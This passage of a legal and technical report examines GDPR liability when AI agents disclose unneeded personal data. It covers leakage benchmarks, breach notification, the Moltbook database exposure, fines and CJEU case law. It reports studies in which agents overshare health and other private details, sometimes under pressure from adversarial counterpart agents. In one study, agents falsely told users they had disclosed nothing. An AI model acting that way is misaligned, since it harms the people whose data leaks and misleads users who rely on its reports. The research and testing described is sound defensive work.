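On this reasoning, the Linux Foundation is probably not a controller for the patient's booking. Anyone can implement A2A or MCP without joining an association, and the foundation cannot stop an airline from using a published specification. A2A leaves authorisation to each company and has no equivalent of the TC String. MCP includes an instruction for developers to obtain consent, but no required format for encoding the answer. The large companies on A2A's steering committee, listed by DSR Corporation, also influence the standard, but helping to write a message format is very different from deciding why an airline stores a diagnosis.

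The question is harder to answer for protocols that encode a person's choices. UCP's consent fields resemble a very simple TC String, and Google has a commercial interest in purchases made through its own services. Google is likely to be a controller for its own shopping agent, so the question is whether it would also be one when another company's assistant sends the same fields to a shop. If that company can use the specification freely and Google never receives the data or polices the exchange, the comparison with IAB Europe seems weak.

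The case for holding a standard's steward liable would be stronger if the steward ran a certification scheme, keeping a list of approved agents, auditing their consent records and removing those that broke the rules. Such a scheme would do the most to make agents' claims about permission trustworthy, but it would also give the steward the kind of control that IAB Europe had. A standards body could reduce its risk of liability by leaving certification to independent organisations and not requiring access to users' records.

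A steward could also gain influence without any formal power to exclude. If most customers used one company's assistant, shops would have to follow its protocol even if no contract required it. The EDPB's test is based on actual influence, so a regulator could take this into account. But the regulator would still have to show that the steward used its market power to help decide why and how companies process personal data.

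## Testing whether an agent discloses more than it should

None of the agent protocols prevents an assistant from adding a diagnosis to a booking, so a reviewer needs to know how often the assistant does this. The reviewer can't work that out from one message log or one incident. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a Toronto man who let Meta's agent Muse sell his keyboard. Muse agreed a deal and gave the buyer the man's home address without his knowledge, and the buyer turned up late at night. Muse might do this in one sale in ten or one in a million. To estimate the rate, someone has to give the agent many similar tasks and count the failures.

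### How to build a disclosure test

A disclosure test needs a task, a store of facts about an invented person, a counterpart that receives the agent's messages, and a way of scoring them. To test the patient's assistant, for example, the tester could fill an invented inbox and calendar with the twelve items, mark five as necessary for the task, and ask the assistant to book a flight with a wheelchair. A second agent would play the airline. The tester would then read everything the assistant sent and record whether it booked the right flight and which of the other seven items it disclosed.

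A test has to measure both task performance and leakage, because an agent that refuses every request leaks nothing. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, therefore reports leakage separately for runs in which the agent attempted the task. Among agents that were about equally useful, leakage differed by more than 80 percentage points, so a provider can't assume that an agent that books flights well also protects personal data.

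The test's data store should contain many more facts than the task needs. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) contains 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, of which the agent needs three. Two professionals, such as healthcare compliance officers, rated each field, and the agent may disclose a field only if both considered it at least probably required.

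Leaks are hard to recognise because agents paraphrase. When El Yagoubi and colleagues checked their scoring method, searching for planted marker phrases found only 8% of leaks. Adding patterns for items such as card numbers raised this to 18%. Adding a language model as a judge raised it to 93%, but the combined method also flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. A provider that filters outgoing messages by pattern alone will probably miss most leaks too.

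An agent can leak information through its behavior, so a test that checks only the text of its messages would miss some leaks. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) examines how an opponent can infer an agent's private limits from the way it bargains. For instance, if an assistant quickly raises its offer for a flight, the other side may guess that the user is desperate for the ticket.

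### Contextual integrity

Testing whether an agent discloses too much requires someone to decide which facts it should withhold. Most of these tests base that decision on contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article, "Privacy as Contextual Integrity". Under this theory, passing on information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Whether it does depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is passed on.

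*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see. The theory also explains what went wrong with the keyboard, because a buyer who collects something normally gets the seller's address only after the seller has agreed to the sale. A fixed list of secret data types would not capture either case.

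Contextual integrity overlaps with the GDPR, under which context matters when a company wants to use data for a new purpose. But social norms and legal rules can differ. Many people would see no harm in an assistant mentioning a knee operation to an airline, even though data minimisation forbids it if the booking doesn't require that information. Conversely, HIPAA permits some disclosures to insurers that patients might find improper.

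### How often current agents overshare

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and documents. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running on GPT-6 Astra sent the hiring manager a sensitive background check. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. The same model's leak rate could differ by more than 10 percentage points between frameworks, so a provider needs to test its whole product, not just the model.

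Agents leaked card numbers at an average rate of 17.1% and booking details at 76.5%. Information from calendars, where the patient's assistant found the client's name, leaked at a higher rate than information from any other source. These figures don't describe everyday use, because the researchers worded the instructions to invite oversharing. They might ask for a self-contained briefing, for example, but they never asked for the private facts themselves.

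How often an agent discloses an unneeded fact depends heavily on the kind of fact. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 265 workplace scenarios in which colleagues share one system. When a single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol gathered information for a task, it included 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, 35.7% of the private details attached to a needed fact, and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but weren't needed. The patient's diagnosis was attached to a needed fact, since it arrived in the same reply as her flying date. A provider that tests its agent only with obviously irrelevant secrets will underestimate how much the agent discloses.

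Newer models still disclose more than they should. GPT-6 Astra did best among the single agents, but even with a strong privacy instruction it included 19.3% of the inappropriate facts in at least one of three runs.

Some commercial products do much better. *SPILLage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Atlas and Brave's browsing agent consistently completed their tasks without oversharing. But Perplexity Comet sometimes pasted large parts of users' conversations into other companies' search boxes, including details of medication and past trauma. Oversharing is therefore avoidable, at least for the tasks in that test.

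A provider can't find out whether an agent discloses too much by asking it. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 sessions in which web-browsing agents had leaked something, and in 34.5% of them the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details. Checking that a model knows what is sensitive isn't enough either. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites earlier work in which models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions.

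### Longer conversations and more demanding counterparts

Most bookings take several messages, so a single-message test can miss leaks. Sharma and colleagues gave each agent an invented person's memories, paired the agents, and ran 4,410 combinations of people and tasks. Without a privacy instruction, one small reasoning model leaked about three times as much over six turns as over one. A Llama model leaked 1.4 times as much, and a third model showed no increase. In the longer conversations, leakage usually peaked in the first turn or two, so a control that starts only after a suspicious exchange may come too late.

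The receiving model made almost no difference in that experiment, but the receivers were cooperative. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tests assistants against an outside agent that asks for too much, more like the false hotel agent described earlier. The outside agent sells travel, property or insurance and gives a plausible reason for each of its 611 improper requests. In the travel tasks, GPT-5 disclosed the requested information 88.5% of the time and completed 96.6% of the plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed it 27.6% of the time but completed only 83.1% of the plan.

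Many of these leaks gave the other side too much detail about something it did need to know. In one property search, the other side needed to know that the family wanted a guest room, but not that the wife's parents visited every month from Vancouver. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed the excessive detail in more than 90% of such cases in the property and insurance tasks. A test of the patient's assistant should likewise distinguish "can't manage steps" from "can't manage steps after knee surgery", because a score based only on whether the assistant mentioned her mobility would be the same for both.

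Negotiations are harder still, because revealing the secret can help to reach a deal. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) describes 200 simulated negotiations among three to seven agents, lasting up to ten rounds. GPT-5 leaked 35.1% of the private facts, fully or in part, when it wasn't told which facts were private, and 25.0% when explicitly instructed not to disclose them. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 56.0% without the instruction and 50.7% with it. Most of these leaks were hints, but a hint about the lowest price an agent's employer will accept could be all the employer's client needs to negotiate a lower price. Even the most successful model reached agreement in only 13.5% of cases, so the agents gained little from these disclosures.

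These percentages are not directly comparable. Guo and colleagues measure the share of tasks with at least one leak, while Juneja and colleagues measure the share of private facts that leaked. An agent that leaks one private fact out of ten in every task would score 100% by the first method and 10% by the second.

### Final outputs and messages between agents

A reviewer who reads only an agent's final answer will miss many leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran five models on their 1,000 scenarios, both as a single agent and as a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. The final answer leaked in 43.2% of runs with one agent and 27.2% with two, but the messages between the two agents leaked in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, the messages or shared memory leaked even though the final answer did not.

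Those messages stayed inside one system, so HIPAA would usually treat them as internal uses rather than disclosures. The assistant's message to the airline went to another company, so it is more like the data an agent passes to an outside tool. In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents passed unneeded sensitive data to such tools in 62% to 86% of cases. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found an unneeded item in 81% to 88% of tool calls, but it used only 20 tasks, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office.

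Sending fewer messages doesn't necessarily reduce exposure. When Gupta and colleagues gave agents private and shared memory, the agents sent fewer messages because they could look facts up. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong colleague rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy instruction. A test should therefore cover every route in the flow record, including memory and logs.

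### Tests based on legal rules

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents against law rather than social norms. It gave agents innocent requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, then compared their tool calls with a list of answers based on EU legislation. The best of seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully 55.3% of the time, and the worst did so 38.1% of the time. Adding the text of the relevant law to Gemini's instructions made little difference, so including Article 5 of the GDPR in a prompt is unlikely to help a provider much.

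The 55.3% figure covers six areas of law, only one of which is data protection, so it is not a rate of GDPR compliance. It also covers only the agent's first turn and leaves out runs in which the agent didn't call the necessary tool.

Guo and colleagues used a language model to check whether the text of a policy or law, such as the GDPR, prohibited each disclosure in their test. Agents broke general provisions such as Article 6 more often than the specific rules on special category data. AgentDAM (2025) tests data minimisation in agents that browse the web. El Yagoubi and colleagues count 246 scenarios in it, and according to *ToolMinimize*, it found that agents tend to use sensitive data unnecessarily. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier test, PrivacyLens (2024), found substantial leakage even with privacy instructions.

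### What prompts, filters and training changed

The simplest control is a prompt that tells the agent to protect personal information. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, such a prompt reduced leakage by about 61% on average and had almost no effect on the task. But the reduction varied widely between models and was small for the Llama models. A prompt that stressed completing the task increased leakage by 39%.

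Where the provider applies the control also matters. In a smaller set of scenarios without attackers, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that a privacy prompt reduced leaks in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal channels only from 31% to 29%. A filter on final outputs reduced leaks there to 1% but did not reduce leaks in the internal channels, which it did not check. The patient's provider would need to filter the message to the airline, not the confirmation that the patient reads.

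Training agents to leak less has had mixed results. *PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reduced leakage by up to 12.32% while keeping the agent about as helpful. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) found that having a model reason about contextual integrity reduced leaks but made it somewhat less helpful. Rewarding the model for appropriate disclosures as well as penalising inappropriate ones reduced leaks further without that loss. A small model that other researchers had trained for privacy did badly in Gupta and colleagues' tests, possibly because of its size.

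| Control | Tested by | Change in leaks | Change in task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy prompt | Sharma and colleagues | About 61% lower on average | Almost none on average |
| Filter on messages and memory inside the system | El Yagoubi and colleagues | 31.5% to 2.4% | Successful tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9% |
| PrivacyChecker, a filter on what the agent gathers | Gupta and colleagues | 24.8% to 6% | Needed facts gathered fell from 97.0% to 77.9% |
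| Small privacy-trained model instead of a general one | Gupta and colleagues | 24.8% to 76.2% | Needed facts gathered fell from 97.0% to 75.1% |
| Privacy training | Cheng and colleagues | Up to 12.32% lower | About the same helpfulness |

A filter can harm the person it protects by removing facts the assistant needs. If PrivacyChecker's result carried over to bookings, the assistant would lose about a fifth of those facts, possibly including the wheelchair request. The provider would have to test a fixed booking form in the same way.

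### How many trials are enough

Suppose the provider runs its assistant through 600 bookings and finds no wrongful disclosure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 600 clean results is (1 − *p*)^600. Setting this to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/600), or about 0.5%. This is the 95% upper bound, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound.

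If the assistant sends 200,000 messages a year, a rate of 0.5% means about 1,000 wrongful disclosures. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 1,000.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Wrongful disclosures it still allows in 200,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 9,700 |
| 600 | 0.5% | About 1,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | About 100 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | About 10 |

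A single failure in 600 trials raises the bound to about 0.8%, or nearly 1,600 messages a year.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but they often aren't. The 600 requests in *EU-Agent-Bench* are variants of 60 that people wrote, and a model that mishandles one variant will probably mishandle others like it. When Lichkovski and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval for one model, Qwen3 8B, widened from 6.4 to 16.3 percentage points. In the worst case, 600 variants of 60 bookings provide no more information than 60 trials, so the bound rises from 0.5% to 4.9%.

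Running each task only once can also miss failures. Guo and colleagues found that running every task five times raised the share of tasks with a leak by 4 to 19 percentage points. If an assistant leaks one time in ten on a task, five runs have a 41% chance of revealing the leak, compared with 10% for a single run. Repeated runs help find weaknesses, but they don't replace testing a wider range of tasks.

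At the error rates El Yagoubi and colleagues measured, the judge would raise about 29 false alarms in 600 harmless messages, so a person has to check whatever it flags. It would also miss about 7% of real leaks, which raises the upper bound on the leak rate after 600 clean results from 0.50% to about 0.53%.

The bound applies only to messages like those in the test. A provider needs difficult cases to find out how its assistant fails, and a representative sample of ordinary bookings to estimate how often it fails. A failure rate calculated from both sets combined would not be accurate for either one.

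### What a regulator can learn from the results

Article 24 of the GDPR requires controllers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" and to be able to demonstrate that their processing complies. Article 25 applies the same standard to data minimisation and takes into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. Article 32, which covers security, expressly mentions regular testing. None of these articles sets a maximum leakage rate below which an assistant would pass.

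Test results can still show that the provider looked for the problem before launch, knew roughly how large it was and chose its controls on evidence. A provider that tried a prompt, a filter and a fixed form, and kept the one that stopped most leaks at an acceptable cost, can make a good case that its measures were appropriate. The same evidence can count against a provider that left out a cheap, effective control.

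Published benchmarks are weaker evidence than the provider's own tests. They use invented people, and the memories in *Loose Lips* come from only ten profiles. A real inbox has old threads, nicknames and half-finished plans that make it harder to tell which details a booking requires. Testing on real inboxes would be more realistic, but it would mean processing the data of everyone who wrote to their owners. Reviewing a small sample of outgoing messages after launch is a reasonable compromise, provided the provider has a legal basis for it and deletes the sample afterwards.

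Benchmarks also depend on someone's view of what is appropriate to disclose. In *Loose Lips*, GPT-5 decided which facts the agents should have withheld. Gupta and colleagues asked people to check their labels, and the people agreed with 86.5% of the judgements about whether a fact was appropriate for the task. That level of agreement is good for research, but a regulator also has to apply the law to the cases where people disagreed. Before testing begins, the provider should have a lawyer mark which items each type of task needs and record the reasons.

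Results also go out of date. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran their experiments between October 2025 and January 2026 on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their percentages are weak evidence about an assistant that runs on a current model. A provider should repeat its own tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the memory. It should record which version it tested, because a regulator will want to know whether that version sent the message to the airline.

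The industry has not agreed on a standard test. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, has drafted a list of risks and aims to have benchmarks based on it in 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*). Until then, a regulator will have to examine how each provider chose its test tasks and counted leaks.

Not testing would be a mistake under the GDPR, because without results providers could hardly demonstrate compliance. Some may still conclude that it is safer not to test, because a bad result proves that they knew about the problem.

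## After a wrongful disclosure

In the Madrid version, the patient learns about the message on the day of her flight, when a check-in clerk reads her diagnosis off the screen and asks about her knee. She complains to the assistant's provider that evening. The provider has to try to get the data back, decide whether to tell a regulator, and prepare for a possible fine or lawsuit.

### Whether the message was a personal data breach

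The duty to notify applies only to a "personal data breach", which, as the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) explain, is a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". The resulting harm need not be financial and can include discrimination, identity theft or simply losing control over one's data.

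The provider could object that nobody broke into its systems. The assistant logged in properly and wrote to the airline the patient wanted to fly with. On this view the message broke the rules on data minimisation but had nothing to do with security.

European regulators can treat a disclosure as a data breach even without a break-in. The EDPB has published what JD Supra describes as 18 fictitious but representative scenarios, several of which involve only misdirected post or email. In one, the organiser of a language course emails the participant list to 15 former participants instead of the hotel. apd.cat's *On April 2, the AEPD learned of the leak* (2026) describes a real incident in Spain, in which documents with names, identity numbers and signatures went to the wrong recipient during an administrative procedure.

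Those messages reached the wrong people, whereas the airline was the intended recipient but received the wrong content. A closer precedent is the Irish DPC's 2022 decision to fine Bank of Ireland €463,000. Because of faults in its data feed, the bank had sent incorrect information about customers to the national credit register, which was entitled to receive its data. The DPC first considered whether the 22 incidents were personal data breaches, and found that 19 were.

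Disclosing unnecessary data is not always a breach. If an airline's web form asks for a passenger's title without needing it, the airline has decided to collect too much, which is an infringement but hardly a security incident. Disclosing the diagnosis is different because nobody at the provider decided to send it. The provider could avoid the duty to notify by arguing that it designed its assistant to share everything, but it would then be admitting that it deliberately broke more serious rules.

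### Who must notify, and when the 72 hours start

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must notify the regulator of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected as well if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

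The assistant's provider is probably the controller for the message, so it has to give notice of the disclosure. Its model host, as a processor, must tell the provider about any breach it discovers on its own systems. The airline didn't cause this disclosure, but it must assess its own conduct, since its booking system showed the diagnosis to check-in staff. The clinic should check whether the patient's authorisation covered its reply to the assistant.

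The EDPB expects a provider without an office in the EU to notify the authority in every member state where affected people live, even if the provider has appointed an EU representative. If the sister lives in Lisbon, for example, the provider may have to notify the Portuguese authority as well as the AEPD.

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, not when the assistant sends the message. The EDPB treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A controller that receives a complaint may investigate briefly before the 72 hours start. If the patient complains on Friday evening and an engineer opens the log at 10:00 on Monday and finds the diagnosis, the deadline is 10:00 on Thursday, although the regulator may ask why nobody checked the log over the weekend.

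It is less clear what happens if software detects the problem first. A filter might flag the message within a second and put it in a queue that no employee reads. The organisation has to be aware, and an unread alert probably doesn't make it so. But the EDPB also expects controllers to have procedures that detect breaches and bring them to the right people, and a provider that ignores its own alerts falls short of that expectation.

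If the breach happens at a processor, the EDPB considers the controller aware once the processor has informed it. The software company that runs the clinic's agent therefore has to report quickly, but its discovery doesn't start the clinic's 72 hours. HIPAA can be stricter, because a vendor's knowledge sometimes counts as the clinic's.

According to Wyrick's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, a controller need not fully assess the risk before notifying, and investigating probably won't extend its deadline. Article 33 lets the provider send the essentials first and the rest later. The essentials are what happened, roughly how many people and records it involved, the likely consequences, and what the provider is doing about it.

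Here the provider should notify the regulator. The message combined health data with a name, a date of birth and an insurance number, and at least one stranger read it. It is debatable whether the risk to the patient is high enough to require telling her, but she already knows about the diagnosis and would want to know about the insurance number. The sister's phone number alone probably doesn't meet the threshold. In the EDPB's language course example, two participants had stated a food intolerance, yet the organiser only had to record the breach internally.

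The provider also has to check whether the same fault affected other bookings. The patient complained about one message, but a search of the logs might find thousands of similar disclosures.

### Proposed changes to the deadline

The Digital Omnibus would relax these duties. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the Commission's plan to extend the deadline to 96 hours, focus on higher-risk incidents and introduce a common reporting template. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) explains that companies would only have to notify regulators of breaches likely to cause a high risk. The provider could then argue that it need not report a single oversharing message to anyone. That would reduce paperwork but make it harder for regulators to notice many assistants making the same small mistake.

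The Council prefers a reporting point in each member state over the Commission's single EU portal, and would add an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) said in November that no right or obligation had changed yet.

### What the provider can get back from the airline

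An agent can't unsend a message. A2A lets a client cancel a task that is still running, but cancelling doesn't erase what the other agent has already received, so the provider has to ask the airline directly to delete the data.

The airline should agree, because it has no legal basis for keeping the diagnosis. The patient can also demand erasure under Article 17. Article 19 then requires the airline to pass the request on to everyone who received the data from it, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The flow record from the start of the review shows where the data went.

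| Copy of the diagnosis | Who can delete it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's memory | Provider or patient | Stays until the patient deletes it |
| Provider's log | Provider | Expires after 90 days |
| Provider's model host | Host, on the provider's instructions | Expires after 30 days |
| Airline's booking record | Airline | Stays for three years |
| Airline's log | Airline | Stays for one year |
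| Airline's model host | Host, on the airline's instructions | Expires after 30 days |

Deleting the diagnosis from the booking record is the most urgent step because staff can read it there, though this can't make the clerk forget it. If the airline's agent has its own memory, the airline must delete the diagnosis from that too.

If the recipient deletes the data quickly and credibly, the risk can fall enough to change the provider's duties. The EDPB accepts that a controller may consider its trust in the recipient, for instance because the two have an established relationship and the recipient has confirmed deletion. It says this trust reduces the consequences of a breach but doesn't mean that no breach occurred. Such trust is harder to establish with an airline that the assistant found an hour earlier than with a long-standing supplier.

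Deleting everything immediately would also destroy the evidence. Article 17 allows a company to keep data it needs for legal claims, so the provider should preserve one copy of the message with restricted access. The airline only needs to record which items it deleted, from where and when.

### The Moltbook exposure

An incident at Moltbook in early 2026 shows what happens to messages between agents when a platform stores them badly. Moltbook was a social network where AI agents posted, commented and sent each other private messages. Its founder announced that AI had written all of its code.

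On 31 January 2026 the security company Wiz found that a key in Moltbook's public code gave anyone full access to the site's database. This kind of key can safely be public if the database restricts what its holder may see, but Moltbook had not set those restrictions. Anyone could read and change the platform's data without logging in, as Fortune (2026) also reported.

According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database contained access tokens for 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. The agents belonged to about 17,000 people. Most of the email addresses came from people who had signed up for early access to a developer product. Some of the conversations contained access keys for other companies' services, including OpenAI's, which agents had sent each other in plain text.

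Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC. Moltbook secured the private messages at 00:13. It secured the last tables at 01:00, after Wiz had found further gaps.

Moltbook's repair took only three hours, but it didn't remove the duty to notify if the GDPR applied. Closing the database stopped further access but didn't show who had already read it. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, so Moltbook could not assume that only Wiz had accessed the data. If Wiz's report made Moltbook aware of the breach, the 72-hour notification deadline was 22:06 UTC on 3 February. The deadline could have been somewhat later if Moltbook first needed a short investigation to confirm the breach.

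In the Moltbook case, unlike the patient's, no agent chose the wrong recipient. The agents wrote to each other on a channel that seemed private, and the platform exposed their messages. This was a breach of security in the ordinary sense, so there would be no argument about the definition. For an assistant's provider, it shows that a recipient's mistakes can also expose any unnecessary data the assistant sends. If the airline later left its database open, the patient's diagnosis would be in it only because her assistant had sent it.

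### How large a fine could be

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two maximum fines. The lower is €10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, and the upper is €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher in each case. The provider could face both.

| What the provider did | GDPR articles | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Sent health data without a legal basis or need | 5, 6 and 9 | €20 million or 4% |
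| Didn't inform the sister | 14 | €20 million or 4% |
| Designed the assistant without adequate limits on what it sends | 25 and 32 | €10 million or 2% |
| Didn't carry out an impact assessment | 35 | €10 million or 2% |
| Notified the regulator late or not at all | 33 | €10 million or 2% |

For a provider with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fines are €40 million and €80 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the percentages give only €2 million and €4 million, so the fixed amounts apply. If a provider breaks several rules in one set of linked operations, the total fine may not exceed the maximum for the most serious infringement.

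The actual fine for one message would be far smaller. Regulators have to consider how serious the infringement was, how many people it affected, what kind of data it involved and what the company did to limit the damage. They can issue a reprimand instead. An order to stop the assistant from sending messages until the provider fixes it might cost the company more than a fine. Failing to report a breach can itself lead to a sanction, according to Michalsons' *EDPB publishes guidelines on personal data breach notifications*.

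### Intent, negligence and the acts of a processor

A regulator can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. The CJEU established this in December 2023 in Deutsche Wohnen (C-807/21). The Berlin regulator had fined a property company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary, and the company objected that German law required the regulator to identify a responsible manager first.

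The court rejected that requirement. A company is liable for the actions of anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its management knew nothing. It is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the GDPR.

This suits cases about agents rather well. The regulator can ask what the provider should have known, without having to find the engineer who wrote the faulty instruction. Published tests have repeatedly shown that agents overshare, so a provider that never tested its own could hardly claim to have been unaware of the problem. A provider that avoided testing in order not to know would be no better off. A provider that tested thoroughly, added controls that worked and then suffered a rare failure has a more promising defence. It may not have been negligent, in which case the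 regulator can't fine it.

On the same day the court decided C-683/21, which concerned a Covid-19 app in Lithuania. The national public health centre had commissioned the app from a private company but never completed the purchase. The regulator fined the centre €12,000 and the developer €3,000. The court held that a controller can be fined for what a processor does on its behalf, with exceptions if the processor:

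- used the data for its own purposes
- processed it in a way incompatible with the arrangements the controller had set
- acted in a way to which the controller could not reasonably be thought to have agreed

In the clinic example, an agent run by a software company sent a diagnosis to a comparison website. If the clinic had approved only physiotherapists as recipients, the second exception should protect it from a fine for the software company's act. If it had told the agent to contact anyone who might help, the exception wouldn't apply. Either way, the regulator could still examine whether the clinic chose and supervised the company properly.

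### "The agent did it on its own"

The provider's most natural defence to a damages claim is that it never told the assistant to mention the diagnosis. Article 82(3) exempts a company that proves it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

The CJEU dealt with a similar excuse in April 2024 in juris (C-741/21). A German lawyer had told juris, a company that runs a legal database, to stop using his data for advertising, but it kept sending him advertising letters. The company said that it had a system for handling objections and that someone working for it had not followed instructions. The court held that a controller can't escape liability simply by pointing to such a failure, because it has to make sure that people under its authority follow its instructions. It would have to prove that no breach of its own duties caused the damage.

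The judgment doesn't apply directly to software. It rests on Article 29 of the GDPR, which concerns "any person acting under the authority of the controller", and an AI agent isn't a person. The provider could try to rely on this difference, and might add that an employee understands an instruction and chooses to disobey it, whereas a language model sometimes fails in ways that even its developers can't predict or fully explain.

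Neither point helps much. If a company can't blame an employee, who has a will of their own and may have ignored explicit orders, it seems odd to let it blame a tool it selected, configured and put on the market. The tool was also known to be unpredictable. An agent acts on its own because somebody gave it that freedom, and according to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, the AEPD expects controllers to define and document how much autonomy an agent has, in line with the context and the risk.

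The analogy is weaker if an outsider caused the failure, for example if the false hotel agent described earlier had tricked the assistant into revealing the diagnosis. In C-340/21, hackers had stolen data on millions of people from Bulgaria's revenue agency and published it online. The CJEU held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate, but that the controller has to prove they were appropriate. It also held that the controller doesn't escape liability just because a third party did the damage. A provider that had tested its assistant against manipulation and followed the AEPD's Rule of 2 would have some evidence that its measures were appropriate.

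In the patient's actual case there was no attacker, and evidence of good security doesn't answer the whole claim because the provider also sent health data without a legal basis. In another 2023 judgment, C-667/21, the CJEU held that liability for damages depends on fault, which the law presumes unless the controller disproves it. The defence is therefore much weaker against the patient than against a regulator, which must establish intent or negligence before imposing a fine.

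The EU has no special law on AI liability that would change this, because the Commission withdrew its proposal for one in 2025. Nannini and colleagues include the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that providers of agents must follow. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers medically recognised psychological harm but not privacy violations themselves, so it would help the patient only if the disclosure had made her ill.

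### What the patient has to prove

Article 82 gives anyone who suffers material or non-material damage from an infringement a right to compensation. C-300/21 again involved Österreichische Post, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political preferences. A man felt insulted that it had attributed to him an affinity with a party he disliked, and he asked for €1,000. The CJEU held that compensation requires an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them, so an infringement alone isn't enough. It also held that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

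In the Bulgarian case, the CJEU accepted that the claimant's fear of future misuse of her data could count as damage if the national court found the fear well founded. In a 2024 case, however, an electronics shop mistakenly gave one customer's paperwork to another and got it back within about half an hour. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse isn't damage if no third party had learned what the documents said.

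The most useful precedent for the patient is Quirin Privatbank (C-655/23), from September 2025. A bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone who knew him. The CJEU held that negative feelings such as worry or annoyance can be non-material damage if the person proves both the feelings and their cause.

The patient has good evidence. The log shows that her assistant sent the diagnosis, and the clerk's remark shows that a stranger read it. She can describe being embarrassed in front of other passengers, and perhaps a companion can confirm it. If she also had to pay for a new insurance card, she can claim the cost as material damage.

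Her sister's claim is weaker. An airline has the sister's phone number in its records without a legal basis, which is an infringement. However, nobody has called her, and she would have to show more than a theoretical chance that somebody will. The CJEU accepted in 2024 that even a brief loss of control over personal data can be damage, but she would still have to prove that she suffered damage.

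National courts decide the amount of compensation. It is meant to compensate the person in full, not to punish the company, so courts may not calculate it using the criteria for fines. Awards are often small. In 2024, in a case where strangers had collected data from Facebook profiles, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for loss of control alone. The patient can sue in Spain, where she lives, even though the provider is American. In the UK, the Court of Appeal also held in 2025, in a case about pension statements sent to old addresses, that a claim does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

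### Who pays in the end

Suppose the patient sues only the provider, and a Spanish court awards her €3,000, which would be generous. The provider argues that it should pay only part of this because the clinic volunteered the diagnosis and the airline displayed it to its staff.

That argument fails against the patient, and the provider has to pay her €3,000. Under Article 82(4), if several controllers or processors are involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it. She doesn't have to work out which company did what, and she doesn't bear the loss if one of them goes bankrupt.

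Article 82(5) then lets the provider claim back the others' shares of the compensation, in proportion to their responsibility. Suppose a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the provider, which chose and sent the items, 30% to the airline, which showed them to check-in staff, and 10% to the clinic.

| Company | Responsibility | Pays the patient | Pays the provider | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
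| Provider | 60% | €3,000 | – | €1,800 |
| Airline | 30% | €0 | €900 | €900 |
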